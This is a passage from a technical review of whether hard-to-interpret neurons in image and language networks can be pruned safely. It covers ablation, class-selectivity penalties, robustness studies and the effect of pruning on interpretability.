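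If the signs are read this way, removing less selective and less concept-aligned neurons lowered overall accuracy more, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. In the class that suffered most, however, accuracy fell further when the removed neurons were more selective. It also fell further when they were more concept-aligned, but this relationship was weaker, which Zhou and colleagues took to mean that concept-aligned neurons spread their contribution over many classes. Only the size of a neuron's weights was associated with greater damage on both measures.

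Two members of the DeepMind team and a neuroscientist responded in a review article, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). It accepted the link between selectivity and the largest class drop but called it relatively weak, with a correlation of about −0.22. The square of that correlation is about 0.05, so selectivity accounts for only around 5% of the variation in how neurons rank by largest class drop. Some selective neurons were critical to a class, but many could be removed without much harm to any class. By this point the two groups largely agreed about the data but disagreed about whether selective neurons are a good place to start when trying to understand a network.

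Knowing what a neuron detects is more useful for predicting which classes its removal will harm. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 scenes removing a neuron would harm most, using the neuron's overlap with each visual concept. They fitted it on neurons from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on neurons from two others. It was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Versions that used selectivity or correlation with each class did almost as well.

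They also checked whether this damage depends on removing real neurons or would follow from removing any direction in the layer's activity. If h is the layer's activity and q is a random direction of length 1, removing that direction gives

h′ = h − (q · h) q

Ablating an ordinary neuron is the special case where q has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a real neuron reduced accuracy in the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. Luck doesn't explain the difference, because both figures are the worst of many classes and so luck inflates both. Real neurons also mattered more for overall accuracy, but the gap was so small that the team had to magnify the plot's scale to make it visible.

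The control shows that training concentrates information about particular classes in individual neurons. It doesn't compare interpretable neurons with uninterpretable ones, because a rotated direction mixes the activity of both.

### How depth and redundancy distort the comparison

Pooling neurons from different layers can reverse the relation between selectivity and importance, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose three neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. Three neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0, 1 and 2 points. The more selective neurons matter more within each layer, but seem to matter less when the two layers are pooled.

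Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that this explains much of the original claim. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and averaged their results over at least 35 networks per setting. Instead of removing one neuron at a time, they ranked the neurons and removed more and more of them from the top or the bottom of the ranking. One of their rankings used mutual information. Another used a version of class selectivity,

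max over classes y of D(P(T | y) ‖ P(T))

where T records whether the neuron is on or off, P(T) is how often each state occurs overall, P(T | y) is how often it occurs for class y, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. But nearly all of the low-ranked neurons were in the first layer, and the second layer depends on their general-purpose signals. When each layer was ranked separately, removing low-ranked neurons generally did less damage than random removal, and removing high-ranked ones did more. There were exceptions, including the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective neurons did more damage than random removal.

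The same problem may affect the reply by Zhou and colleagues, who seem to have pooled all the neurons of AlexNet when they correlated selectivity with overall accuracy. If neurons in early layers are less selective and ablating them reduces accuracy more, as Morcos and colleagues found in their own networks, some of that correlation may be due to differences in depth.

Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and still found that selective neurons mattered less in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This may be because DeepMind's convolutional networks were trained with batch normalisation, which keeps each neuron's activity within a standard range. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between their rankings and neurons' importance in networks trained that way.

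In a later test on a larger network, the effect of removing selective neurons also depended on their depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed neurons in order of selectivity, most selective first. In the early and middle parts of the network, this did less damage than removing neurons at random, but in the last part it did more, presumably because those layers supply the evidence for the final choice between classes. Pruning the least selective neurons should therefore work better near the output than in the middle of such a network.

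Redundancy creates a different problem, since ablating duplicate neurons one at a time can make them all look useless even if deleting them together would severely reduce accuracy. Amjad and colleagues found much redundancy in the 500-neuron last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network stopped working, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a critique by Leavitt and Morcos (2020), acknowledges that redundancy is why removing single neurons and removing groups can lead to different conclusions about selectivity.

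Neurons can also be informative only in combination. Suppose that two neurons switch on and off independently, each on half of the time, and that the correct class is A if exactly one of them is on and B otherwise. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, so each has zero mutual information and zero selectivity. Together they determine the class, and ablating either one reduces the network to chance accuracy. Amjad and colleagues use this example to show the limits of their rankings. The same limit applies to interpretability scores, which describe neurons one at a time and may not show what two neurons do together.

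### Neurons that many classes depend on

The best evidence that readable neurons matter more comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the 2018 reply. The team took a VGG-16 image classifier trained on Places and removed each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer in turn, without retraining. After each removal, they measured how well the network could still tell each class from all the others. The test had equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the class, so guessing would score 50%. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the losses in accuracy on separate images, to avoid overrating neurons that looked important by luck.

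The four neurons most important for classifying ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after the team removed larger groups of neurons.

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance: 50) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
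| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing 20 of the layer's 512 neurons left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Failing completely on one class would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so accuracy must have fallen on other scenes too. Removing the other 492 neurons instead left the network able to recognise ski resorts but hardly anything else, so a neuron that is dispensable for one class can be essential for another. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

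Bau and colleagues then counted the classes for which each neuron was among the four most important. Neurons in the top four for more classes matched visual concepts more closely, while those in the top four for only one class or none were less interpretable. This supports the claim of Bai and colleagues more directly than the 2018 correlations do, because it concerns interpretability and compares neurons within a single layer.

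It also seems to conflict with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that removing concept-aligned neurons reduces overall accuracy less, but the two studies measure importance differently. A neuron could be among the top four for ten classes and still have little effect on overall accuracy, if removing it lowers accuracy on those classes only slightly or raises accuracy on others. The 2018 correlation may also reflect differences between layers, as explained above.

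A neuron that is on none of the lists may still be important. The 365 lists have four places each, or 1,460 places for 512 neurons, but a neuron that ranked fifth for every class would not be on any of them.

The overlap score is also biased against detectors of rare objects. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as active at the 1% of image positions where it responds most strongly. If an object covers only 0.05% of positions, a neuron's overlap with it can be at most 0.05, even if the neuron's active region includes every example of the object, because the rest of that region must lie elsewhere. Such an object may well matter to only one kind of scene, in which case its detector would have a low score and appear on only one list, even though a person could easily say what it detects. This could explain part of the link between readability and importance.

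### What follows for pruning

The 2018 studies give no reason to think that uninterpretable neurons are dispensable for average accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity was either unrelated or negatively related to its importance. Zhou and colleagues defended the study of interpretable neurons, but they too found that removing less selective and less concept-aligned neurons reduced overall accuracy more. These results suggest that pruning the lowest-scoring neurons across a whole network should do slightly more harm than pruning at random.

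Deleting ungrouped neurons from the land-cover network did slightly less harm than deleting random ones. The two findings may differ partly because Bai and colleagues measured neither selectivity nor overlap with concepts. They deleted neurons whose labels no other neuron shared, and a neuron that responds to just one class could easily have such a label. If the ungrouped set contained many selective neurons, the two findings would agree, because deleting selective neurons often did little harm in the DeepMind experiments. Going by the reply, the damage would then fall mainly on a few classes, but checking this would require the accuracy for each class.

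The studies also differ in what happened after neurons were deleted. All the ablation studies of image classifiers described here left the rest of the network unchanged, so the fair comparison is with the fixed readout in the land-cover experiment, where pruning clearly hurt performance. The classes are also weighted differently. Each scene in Places has the same number of test images, whereas tomatoes dominate the land-cover data, so neurons that help to recognise common crops matter far more there.

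Redundancy, on the other hand, makes the land-cover result a little more impressive. If neurons with similar labels carry similar signals, deleting a random half of a layer should usually leave some members of each group, while deleting the ungrouped neurons removes signals that may have no substitute. Deleting the ungrouped neurons should therefore harm classification more. Bai and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that many of their ungrouped neurons contributed little to land-cover classification, or that neurons with similar labels were less interchangeable than those labels suggest.

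Bau and colleagues' result is the best support for pruning, but it also points to a danger. Some of the hard-to-describe neurons in VGG-16 were among the most important for exactly one class. Pruning by interpretability would tend to delete these neurons, and overall accuracy would barely fall.

### Later tests on transformers

All of these experiments used fully connected or convolutional networks. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between layers that move information between words and layers of ordinary neurons. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of whether selectivity correlates with importance on a transformer, but several have ablated selective neurons and compared the damage with a control.

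Earlier results on language were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a "sentiment neuron" had little effect on a model's ability to detect sentiment.

The clearest recent result comes from a transformer that solves number puzzles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses 1,000 boards on which two cells could each take only one digit. Fixing the neurons for one of these cells at their mean lowered the probability of the correct move there by 0.59, while the model's score for the other cell rose slightly. Like the bed neuron, these neurons were essential for one output and nearly irrelevant to another. The comparison is well controlled because both effects come from the same board and the same ablation.

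Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, got less consistent results from an audio transformer with 36,864 neurons. When they switched off 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech, accuracy on those two emotions fell. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. In a music test, they switched off 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz. They report that this improved performance on country and pop, while switching off random neurons changed nothing. They attribute the improvement to the model having relied too much on those 26 neurons.

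*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares three ways of choosing 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, to switch off in a language model. Performance fell by 17.8% when the neurons were those whose estimated impact differed most between examples of a target task and random text. It barely changed when they were chosen at random or for having the highest average estimated impact, so a high average doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is important.

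These three studies fit Zhou and colleagues' reply better than the original claim, but they selected neurons for responding to particular inputs, not for being easy to describe. They also provide little evidence about the thousands of less selective neurons, which may matter a lot as a group even if removing 28 of them has no effect.

That group becomes a larger part of the network as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for neurons with closely matching activity in independently trained models. These shared neurons became more selective in larger models, and more of them responded to a single concept. Their number grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and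 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%.

To explain this, Dravid and colleagues propose that networks give the most useful features their own neurons and mix the less useful ones together in shared neurons. If so, a typical readable neuron would matter more than a typical unreadable one, as the pruning claim requires, but the unreadable neurons could still matter a great deal in total. In their model, the importance of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If the list of features is endless, those after the first 100 account for about 8% of the total importance when β is 1.5 and about 60% when β is 1.1. In the second case, deleting the neurons that hold those features would remove most of what the network had learned.

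## Training networks with fewer selective neurons: accuracy and robustness

Ablation experiments remove neurons from a network that has already been trained, so its later layers have learned to use the signals from those neurons. If accuracy falls when a neuron is ablated, this network relies on it, but a network trained without such a neuron might have learned to do the same job another way. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs using a single dog neuron. Ablating that neuron would ruin the recognition of dogs, but if the classifier had been trained without a dog neuron, it might have recognised dogs just as well using ten neurons that each respond to several animals.

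Ablation can't show whether a network needs readable neurons, or whether it would do better with more of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed both questions by training image classifiers to have more or less class selectivity than usual and comparing their accuracy.

### A selectivity term in the training loss

Classifiers usually train to reduce a loss called cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

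loss = −Σ_c y_c · log ŷ_c − α · μ_SI

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and μ_SI is the network's average class selectivity:

μ_SI = (1/L) · Σ_l (1/U_l) · Σ_u SI_u

SI_u is the selectivity of neuron u, on the 0-to-1 scale that Morcos and colleagues used in 2018. U_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and L is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deeper layers, which have more neurons, from dominating. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its neurons represents a class.

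The coefficient α sets how strongly training pushes selectivity up or down. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training pushes it down. A positive α has the opposite effect, and at zero the network trains as usual. For example, when α is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 then lowers the total loss as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

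Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and a ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α, with different random seeds, to separate the effect of selectivity from random variation between training runs.

### Accuracy with less and with more selectivity

Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 and did little harm to the other two networks. The table shows the average selectivity and the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training.

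| Network | Usual selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

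The ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, each with a margin of error below 0.2 points. Every value of α from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant gain, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular value. This is much firmer evidence of an improvement than the land-cover experiment's 0.41-point gain, which had no error bars. Accuracy fell below its usual level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

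A neuron with a selectivity of 0.22 responds about 56% more to the class that activates it most than to the others on average. At 0.09 the difference is about 20%, and at 0.01 it is only 2%. ResNet-20 could still classify CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as usual when its neurons responded nearly equally to every class.

Raising selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the smallest value of α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25% when α reached 5. They considered two explanations other than selectivity itself. The first was that the term killed neurons, which did happen in the ResNet-20. But when they retrained it with a modified non-linear function that prevents neurons from dying, most of the loss remained. The second was that neurons had become selective by staying silent for nearly every image and responding faintly to a few.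 But when the ResNet-20 had lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its neurons still responded to over 80% of the images.

The effect also depended on the layer. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved the ResNet-18's accuracy and had little or no effect on the ResNet-20's. Reducing it in only the last three raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered the ResNet-20's. This fits the ablation results in which selective neurons mattered more near the output.

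It is less clear why the ResNet-18 improved. Many penalties raise accuracy on new images by stopping a network from fitting its training images too closely, and this one may partly do the same. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so overfitting is a real possibility. The two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class, didn't improve. The safer conclusion is that networks learn more selectivity than they need, rather than that selectivity generally harms them.

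### Selectivity in combinations of neurons

A network could keep the penalty low without losing selectivity. As the rotated AlexNet layer showed, a layer can mix its neurons' signals and the next layer can undo the mixing. No single neuron would then respond selectively to cats, but some weighted sum of neurons would be as selective for them as before.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding weighted sums of their neurons that match. Their version gives a distance of zero if one layer is just a rotation of the other. But two networks trained in the same way also differ somewhat, because they start from different random weights. The team therefore compared the distances between penalised and ordinary networks with the distances between networks trained with the same penalty. If the penalty had only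 rotated the activity, the two sets of distances would have been similar. Penalised networks were further from ordinary ones than from each other at every setting except the weakest one for the ResNet-18.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layers, but it doesn't show that selectivity was what changed. For a more direct second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. They fitted the directions on one set of images and measured selectivity on another. The search found less selectivity in networks trained with stronger penalties, so the penalty had also removed some of it from combinations of neurons. They call the result an upper bound, but the search may have missed the best directions, so the true maximum may be higher.

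The second check also helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the network lowers measured selectivity by adding a constant to a neuron's output. A neuron that averages 1 on cats and 0 on everything else has a selectivity of 1. If the network adds 10 to its output for every image, the averages become 11 and 10, and the selectivity falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. The next layer can subtract the 10, so no information is lost. The search subtracts each direction's lowest value before computing selectivity, which should mostly correct for such offsets. Since it still found less selectivity under stronger penalties, offsets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

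Some selectivity survived in combinations of neurons. The search always found combinations that were more selective than the individual neurons, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity was about the same whatever the strength of the penalty. This is expected close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes. The experiment therefore shows that individual neurons don't need to be selective, but not that a classifier can do without directions that separate classes.

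Ablation could help show how much a network relies on directions that represent features. In their critique of interpretability research, Leavitt and Morcos propose comparing a neuron that responds to curves with a direction across many neurons that represents curves. If the network relies more on the direction, removing it should lower accuracy on round objects more than removing the neuron does. Zhou and colleagues' control can't test this because they removed random directions rather than ones chosen to represent something.

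### Selectivity and other kinds of readability

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that class selectivity may mislead people trying to understand networks. That doesn't mean readability in general is misleading. A neuron that detects horizontal edges is easy to describe, but if it responds equally to every class, the penalty on class selectivity doesn't affect it.

Networks may need readable neurons that are selective for simple visual features, even if they don't need neurons that are selective for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that ablating neurons with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle did more damage than ablating neurons with a weak preference.

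However, the penalty also discourages neurons that respond to some concepts broader than a class. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A neuron that averages 1 on every animal class and 0 on every vehicle class has a selectivity of about 0.29, which is above the usual average for the ResNet-20. A network with an average selectivity of 0.01 can have few such neurons. Most of its neurons must have nearly the same average response to animals and vehicles, unless a large offset added to both responses keeps the selectivity low despite the difference.

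This weakens the argument for pruning neurons because they are unselective. In a network trained to have almost no selectivity, such neurons perform nearly all the computation, so a low selectivity score doesn't by itself show that a neuron is useless. But the experiment doesn't show whether the least selective neurons in an ordinary network are useful, since ordinary training may distribute computation differently. Leavitt and Morcos also never deleted neurons in these experiments, and all their networks were fairly small convolutional classifiers.

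### Selective neurons early in training

Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity while training their ResNet-50s to find out why networks learn so much of it if they don't need it. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part.

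In the early and middle parts of the network, ablating selective neurons also did more damage in the first few epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Ablating random neurons did about the same damage throughout training, and even in the first epochs it did more damage than ablating the most selective neurons.

The team then applied the selectivity penalty at different times during training to all but the last part of the network. With a strong penalty (α = −20) from the start, the network learned much less well. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was close to normal. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference even from the start, which agrees with the earlier finding that networks can do without some selectivity. The comparison between start times used five networks per setting.

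Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is essential during a critical early phase and that the selective neurons in a finished network's early and middle layers are mostly left over from that phase. One of their experiments makes "essential" seem too strong. When they applied the strong penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network caught up by about epoch 20. It failed to recover only if the penalty stayed on. So a network can miss the early rise in selectivity and still learn well, as long as it can become selective afterwards.

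They suggest that selectivity rises early because a new network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers can learn the same crude cues for each class. Activity in early and late layers was much more similar at the start of training than later, which supports this explanation but is only a correlation. They leave open how early selectivity helps the network to learn. Making the neurons more selective than usual during this phase didn't help, and large increases did considerable harm.

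If the leftover account is right, a neuron may be easy to label because of what it did early in training rather than what it does in the trained network. Pruning that keeps the most class-selective neurons in early and middle layers could then keep leftovers and delete neurons that the trained network uses more. This would fit the ablation results for those layers. The account may not apply to neurons that are easy to label for other reasons, such as edge detectors.

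### Robustness to corrupted and adversarial images

In a companion study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same penalty to vary selectivity and tested the networks' robustness to two kinds of altered images.

Natural corruptions are changes such as blur, noise or fog, which nobody has designed to fool the network. Adversarial attacks are small changes that someone has calculated to cause a mistake. The attacks in the study use the gradient of the loss, which tells the attacker how each pixel affects the network's error. The simplest attack of this type turns an image x into

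x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Each pixel moves slightly in whichever direction increases the error. A change too small for a person to notice can add up over thousands of pixels and change the predicted class.

Networks with less selective neurons were more robust to natural corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks than networks with more selective neurons. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, so the benefit of low selectivity for corrupted images doesn't extend to every kind of difficult image.

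Two controls make these results more convincing. Reducing selectivity improved some networks on clean images, which would probably make them better on blurred images too, but the team checked that this didn't account for the difference in robustness. They also checked for gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradient is a poor guide to the small changes that would fool the network. Without that check, highly selective networks might have looked robust only because they were harder to attack by this method. The evidence from the larger ResNet-50 is weaker because it comes from only five seeds.

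To explain the opposite effects, Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensionality of the change that altering an image causes inside the network, meaning the number of independent directions in which different alterations move a layer's activity. Reducing selectivity increased this dimensionality for both kinds of alteration, but by much more for adversarial attacks. One interpretation is that a less selective network gives an attacker more directions to exploit, while random noise rarely pushes the activity in the most harmful ones. Leavitt and Morcos varied selectivity directly but only measured dimensionality, so the experiment doesn't establish that dimensionality causes the vulnerability.

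Using selectivity as a defence against attacks would also reduce accuracy on clean images, which fell at every setting that raised selectivity, including the smallest. Even if a network is more robust than similar ones, it can still be easy to fool.

### What this implies for pruned networks

These findings don't establish that deleting the least selective neurons would make a network worse on blurred images and better against attacks. Deleting them raises the average selectivity of the remaining neurons, but it can do so without changing how any of those neurons responds to a given input. If half of a layer's neurons have a selectivity of 0.1 and the other half 0.4, deleting the first half raises the average from 0.25 to 0.4. In the companion study, the whole network learned under the penalty, and every layer could adapt to the others.

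Losing redundant signals could also make the network less robust to both kinds of alteration, regardless of how its average selectivity changes. If the neurons are chosen by their descriptions, as in the land-cover network, average selectivity might not rise at all.

None of the pruning experiments described so far removed neurons for being hard to interpret and then tested the network on corrupted, shifted or adversarial images. The evidence about robustness is therefore indirect, and it doesn't show whether removing these neurons makes a network more or less robust. Some researchers have improved accuracy on new kinds of data by removing particular neurons, but they chose those neurons for their influence on predictions rather than for being hard to interpret.

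Like a test of accuracy, a direct test of robustness should include random pruning as a control. Researchers would need to report accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so that a general loss of performance isn't mistaken for a loss of robustness. They would also need to generate new adversarial images for each pruned network. An attack designed for the original network might fail on a pruned one only because the gradients have changed, which would make the pruned network look more robust than it is.

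## What ordinary pruning does to interpretable neurons and features

If the uninterpretable parts of a network are surplus, pruning by any sensible criterion should tend to remove them first and leave a network that is easier to interpret than the original. This prediction is easier to test than the pruning claim itself, because engineers already prune networks by criteria that ignore interpretability, and a researcher only has to measure interpretability before and after.

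### Removing small weights from a ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) ran this test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They considered three possible outcomes. Pruning might not affect readability until it starts to hurt accuracy. It might improve readability by removing parameters that obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce readability, because a network with fewer parameters has to compress its concepts into forms that are harder to recognise.

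They used iterative magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero a few at a time:

1. Train the network, saving a copy of its weights from early in training.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy and train again.
4. Return to step 2.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so eight rounds leave 16.8% and ten leave 10.7%. Frankle and Bau write that they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but this must be a mistake, because they cite the procedure from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which prunes small weights. The steps in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) also select the lowest values for removal. The procedure resets the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training because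 this works better for large networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed lost no accuracy when training resumed from epoch 6 of 90.

Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with Network Dissection, counting how many of 2,048 neurons near the output matched a visual concept. In all three networks they trained, the count held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern and was about one point below normal with 10% of the weights left. The abstract places the start of the decline at more than 90% of weights removed, but the results place it at about 83%. Labels for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than labels for simpler concepts such as colours and textures.

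Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning has no relation to readability until it damages the network. This is evidence against the prediction that pruning makes more neurons readable, but unreadable neurons could still be the first to go. Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and left every neuron in place, so a count of readable neurons wouldn't reveal this. If 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons were readable and pruning disabled 500 of the others by removing all their connections, the count would still be 1,000. Detecting the change would require counting the neurons that were still active, which Frankle and Bau don't report.

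The readable neurons also seem to have had many connections they didn't need. Suppose half the neurons were readable and held half the weights. Even if every surviving weight belonged to them, they would have kept only about a third of their connections. So unless this part of the network kept far more of its weights than the rest, pruning must have removed most of the connections of many readable neurons without making them unreadable or lowering accuracy.

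Individual neurons also change, even though the total number of readable ones stays fairly steady. With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the originally readable neurons were still readable, and about 70% of those still had the same concept, so only about 56% of the original labels survived. Since the total had fallen only slightly by then, most of the neurons that became unreadable must have been replaced by others that became readable. This suggests that being unreadable is not a sign of being useless, because many unreadable neurons took on a clear role when the network was retrained.

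The 80% figure is also hard to judge without knowing what share of all neurons were readable. If 60% were, then 60% of the original set would still be readable by chance. The reset also helps neurons keep their old roles, because each one restarts from weights that were already leading it towards that role. But retraining from such an early point gives the network a lot of freedom to learn something new. Frankle and Bau note that brief fine-tuning, or removing whole channels, might give different results.

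### Removing whole channels from GoogLeNet

Von Rad and Seuffert filled some of this gap by pruning GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier, in three ways. They removed individual weights, whole output channels (neurons, in the sense used here), or the connections from particular input channels. If pruning removed unreadable channels first, the network's average readability should have risen with the share removed. They found a correlation of only 0.092 between the two, which they considered insignificant. But they pooled the three methods, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing channels.

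Their measure was the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced to replace human raters. For each neuron, the score takes images that activate it strongly and images that activate it weakly, then tests how well a model of visual similarity can tell which group a new image belongs to. A neuron scores well if its strongly activating images look alike and differ from the weakly activating ones. The paper reports that the score correlates well with human judgements.

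Some pruned networks that von Rad and Seuffert had not retrained also scored highly for interpretability, even though their accuracy was around 0.1%, which is what guessing achieves with 1,000 classes. They suggest that the neurons in such a network could still be sorting images cleanly by colour. If so, a pruned network can keep its interpretable neurons after losing the ability to classify images.

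The score was also consistently low in the output layer, where neurons should be easy to interpret because each represents one class, and the images that activate it most should mostly show that class. In the three pruned models that von Rad and Seuffert examined more closely, a class neuron's score had almost no correlation with how accurately the network recognised its class (below 0.09 in each). It is therefore unclear how far to trust the score when it does not change.

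Human ratings avoid this problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from people judging features in six vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It also found no correlation between readability and performance on any of the tasks. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

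Von Rad and Seuffert also found that pruning could raise accuracy. Their best pruned network had lost 60% of its parameters and scored 72.3% after retraining, compared with about 70.3% for the original. But the original reached 72.1% when they trained it for another 50 epochs, so nearly all the gain came from the extra training. The remaining 0.2 points is about the size of the sampling error for a test set of 50,000 images. They also report that removing input connections at random worked remarkably well. A small gain in accuracy after pruning and retraining therefore doesn't show that the pruned parts were harmful, or even that the choice of parts mattered.

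### Attribution maps and concepts in pruned image classifiers

Two studies from 2025 looked at whether people can follow the explanation of a single prediction, which is a different kind of readability. Both used attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. These maps can become clearer without any individual neuron becoming easier to describe.

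Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) with two vision transformers (ViT-B-32 and SwinV2). They trained all four on ImageNet and repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the weights. Instead of resetting the surviving weights, they kept them and repeated the original training schedule. They then compared each attribution map with a hand-drawn outline of the object in the picture. One of their scores is

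RMA = R_within / R_total

where R_total is all the attribution in the map and R_within is the part that falls inside the outline. If the object covers 30% of the picture, a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.3, and a map that stays entirely on the object scores 1.

In the convolutional networks, the scores stayed level or rose as pruning reduced accuracy. In the vision transformers, they generally fell along with accuracy, although scores for some types of map stayed level. Cassano and colleagues call the first pattern a negative correlation and the second a more positive one, but give no coefficients. With only two networks of each type, other differences between the networks could also explain the contrast.

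One of their examples shows how a map can score well when the network is wrong. Given a picture of a tench, a kind of fish, the unpruned ResNet-50 predicted a sturgeon. As pruning continued, the prediction changed to a chameleon and then to a Komodo dragon, and the map increasingly emphasised scaly texture. Attribution on the scales falls inside the fish's outline, so it raises the score even though the network has mistaken the fish for a lizard.

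Cassano and colleagues also report "sweet spots", where pruning improved both accuracy and the map scores. The ResNet-18 had one with 15% of its weights removed, and the ResNet-50 had one at 25.8%. SwinV2 had a partial one at 50%, and ViT-B-32 had none. Since they tested many pruning levels with several scores, a few joint improvements could be due to chance.

The same study tested robustness on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes and pictures with false colours. Accuracy generally fell as pruning continued, and it fell more in the two larger networks than in the two smaller ones. The ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes after rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but this irregular pattern looks more like noise than a benefit of pruning. The study removed weights because they were small, so these results are only weak evidence of what removing uninterpretable neurons would do.

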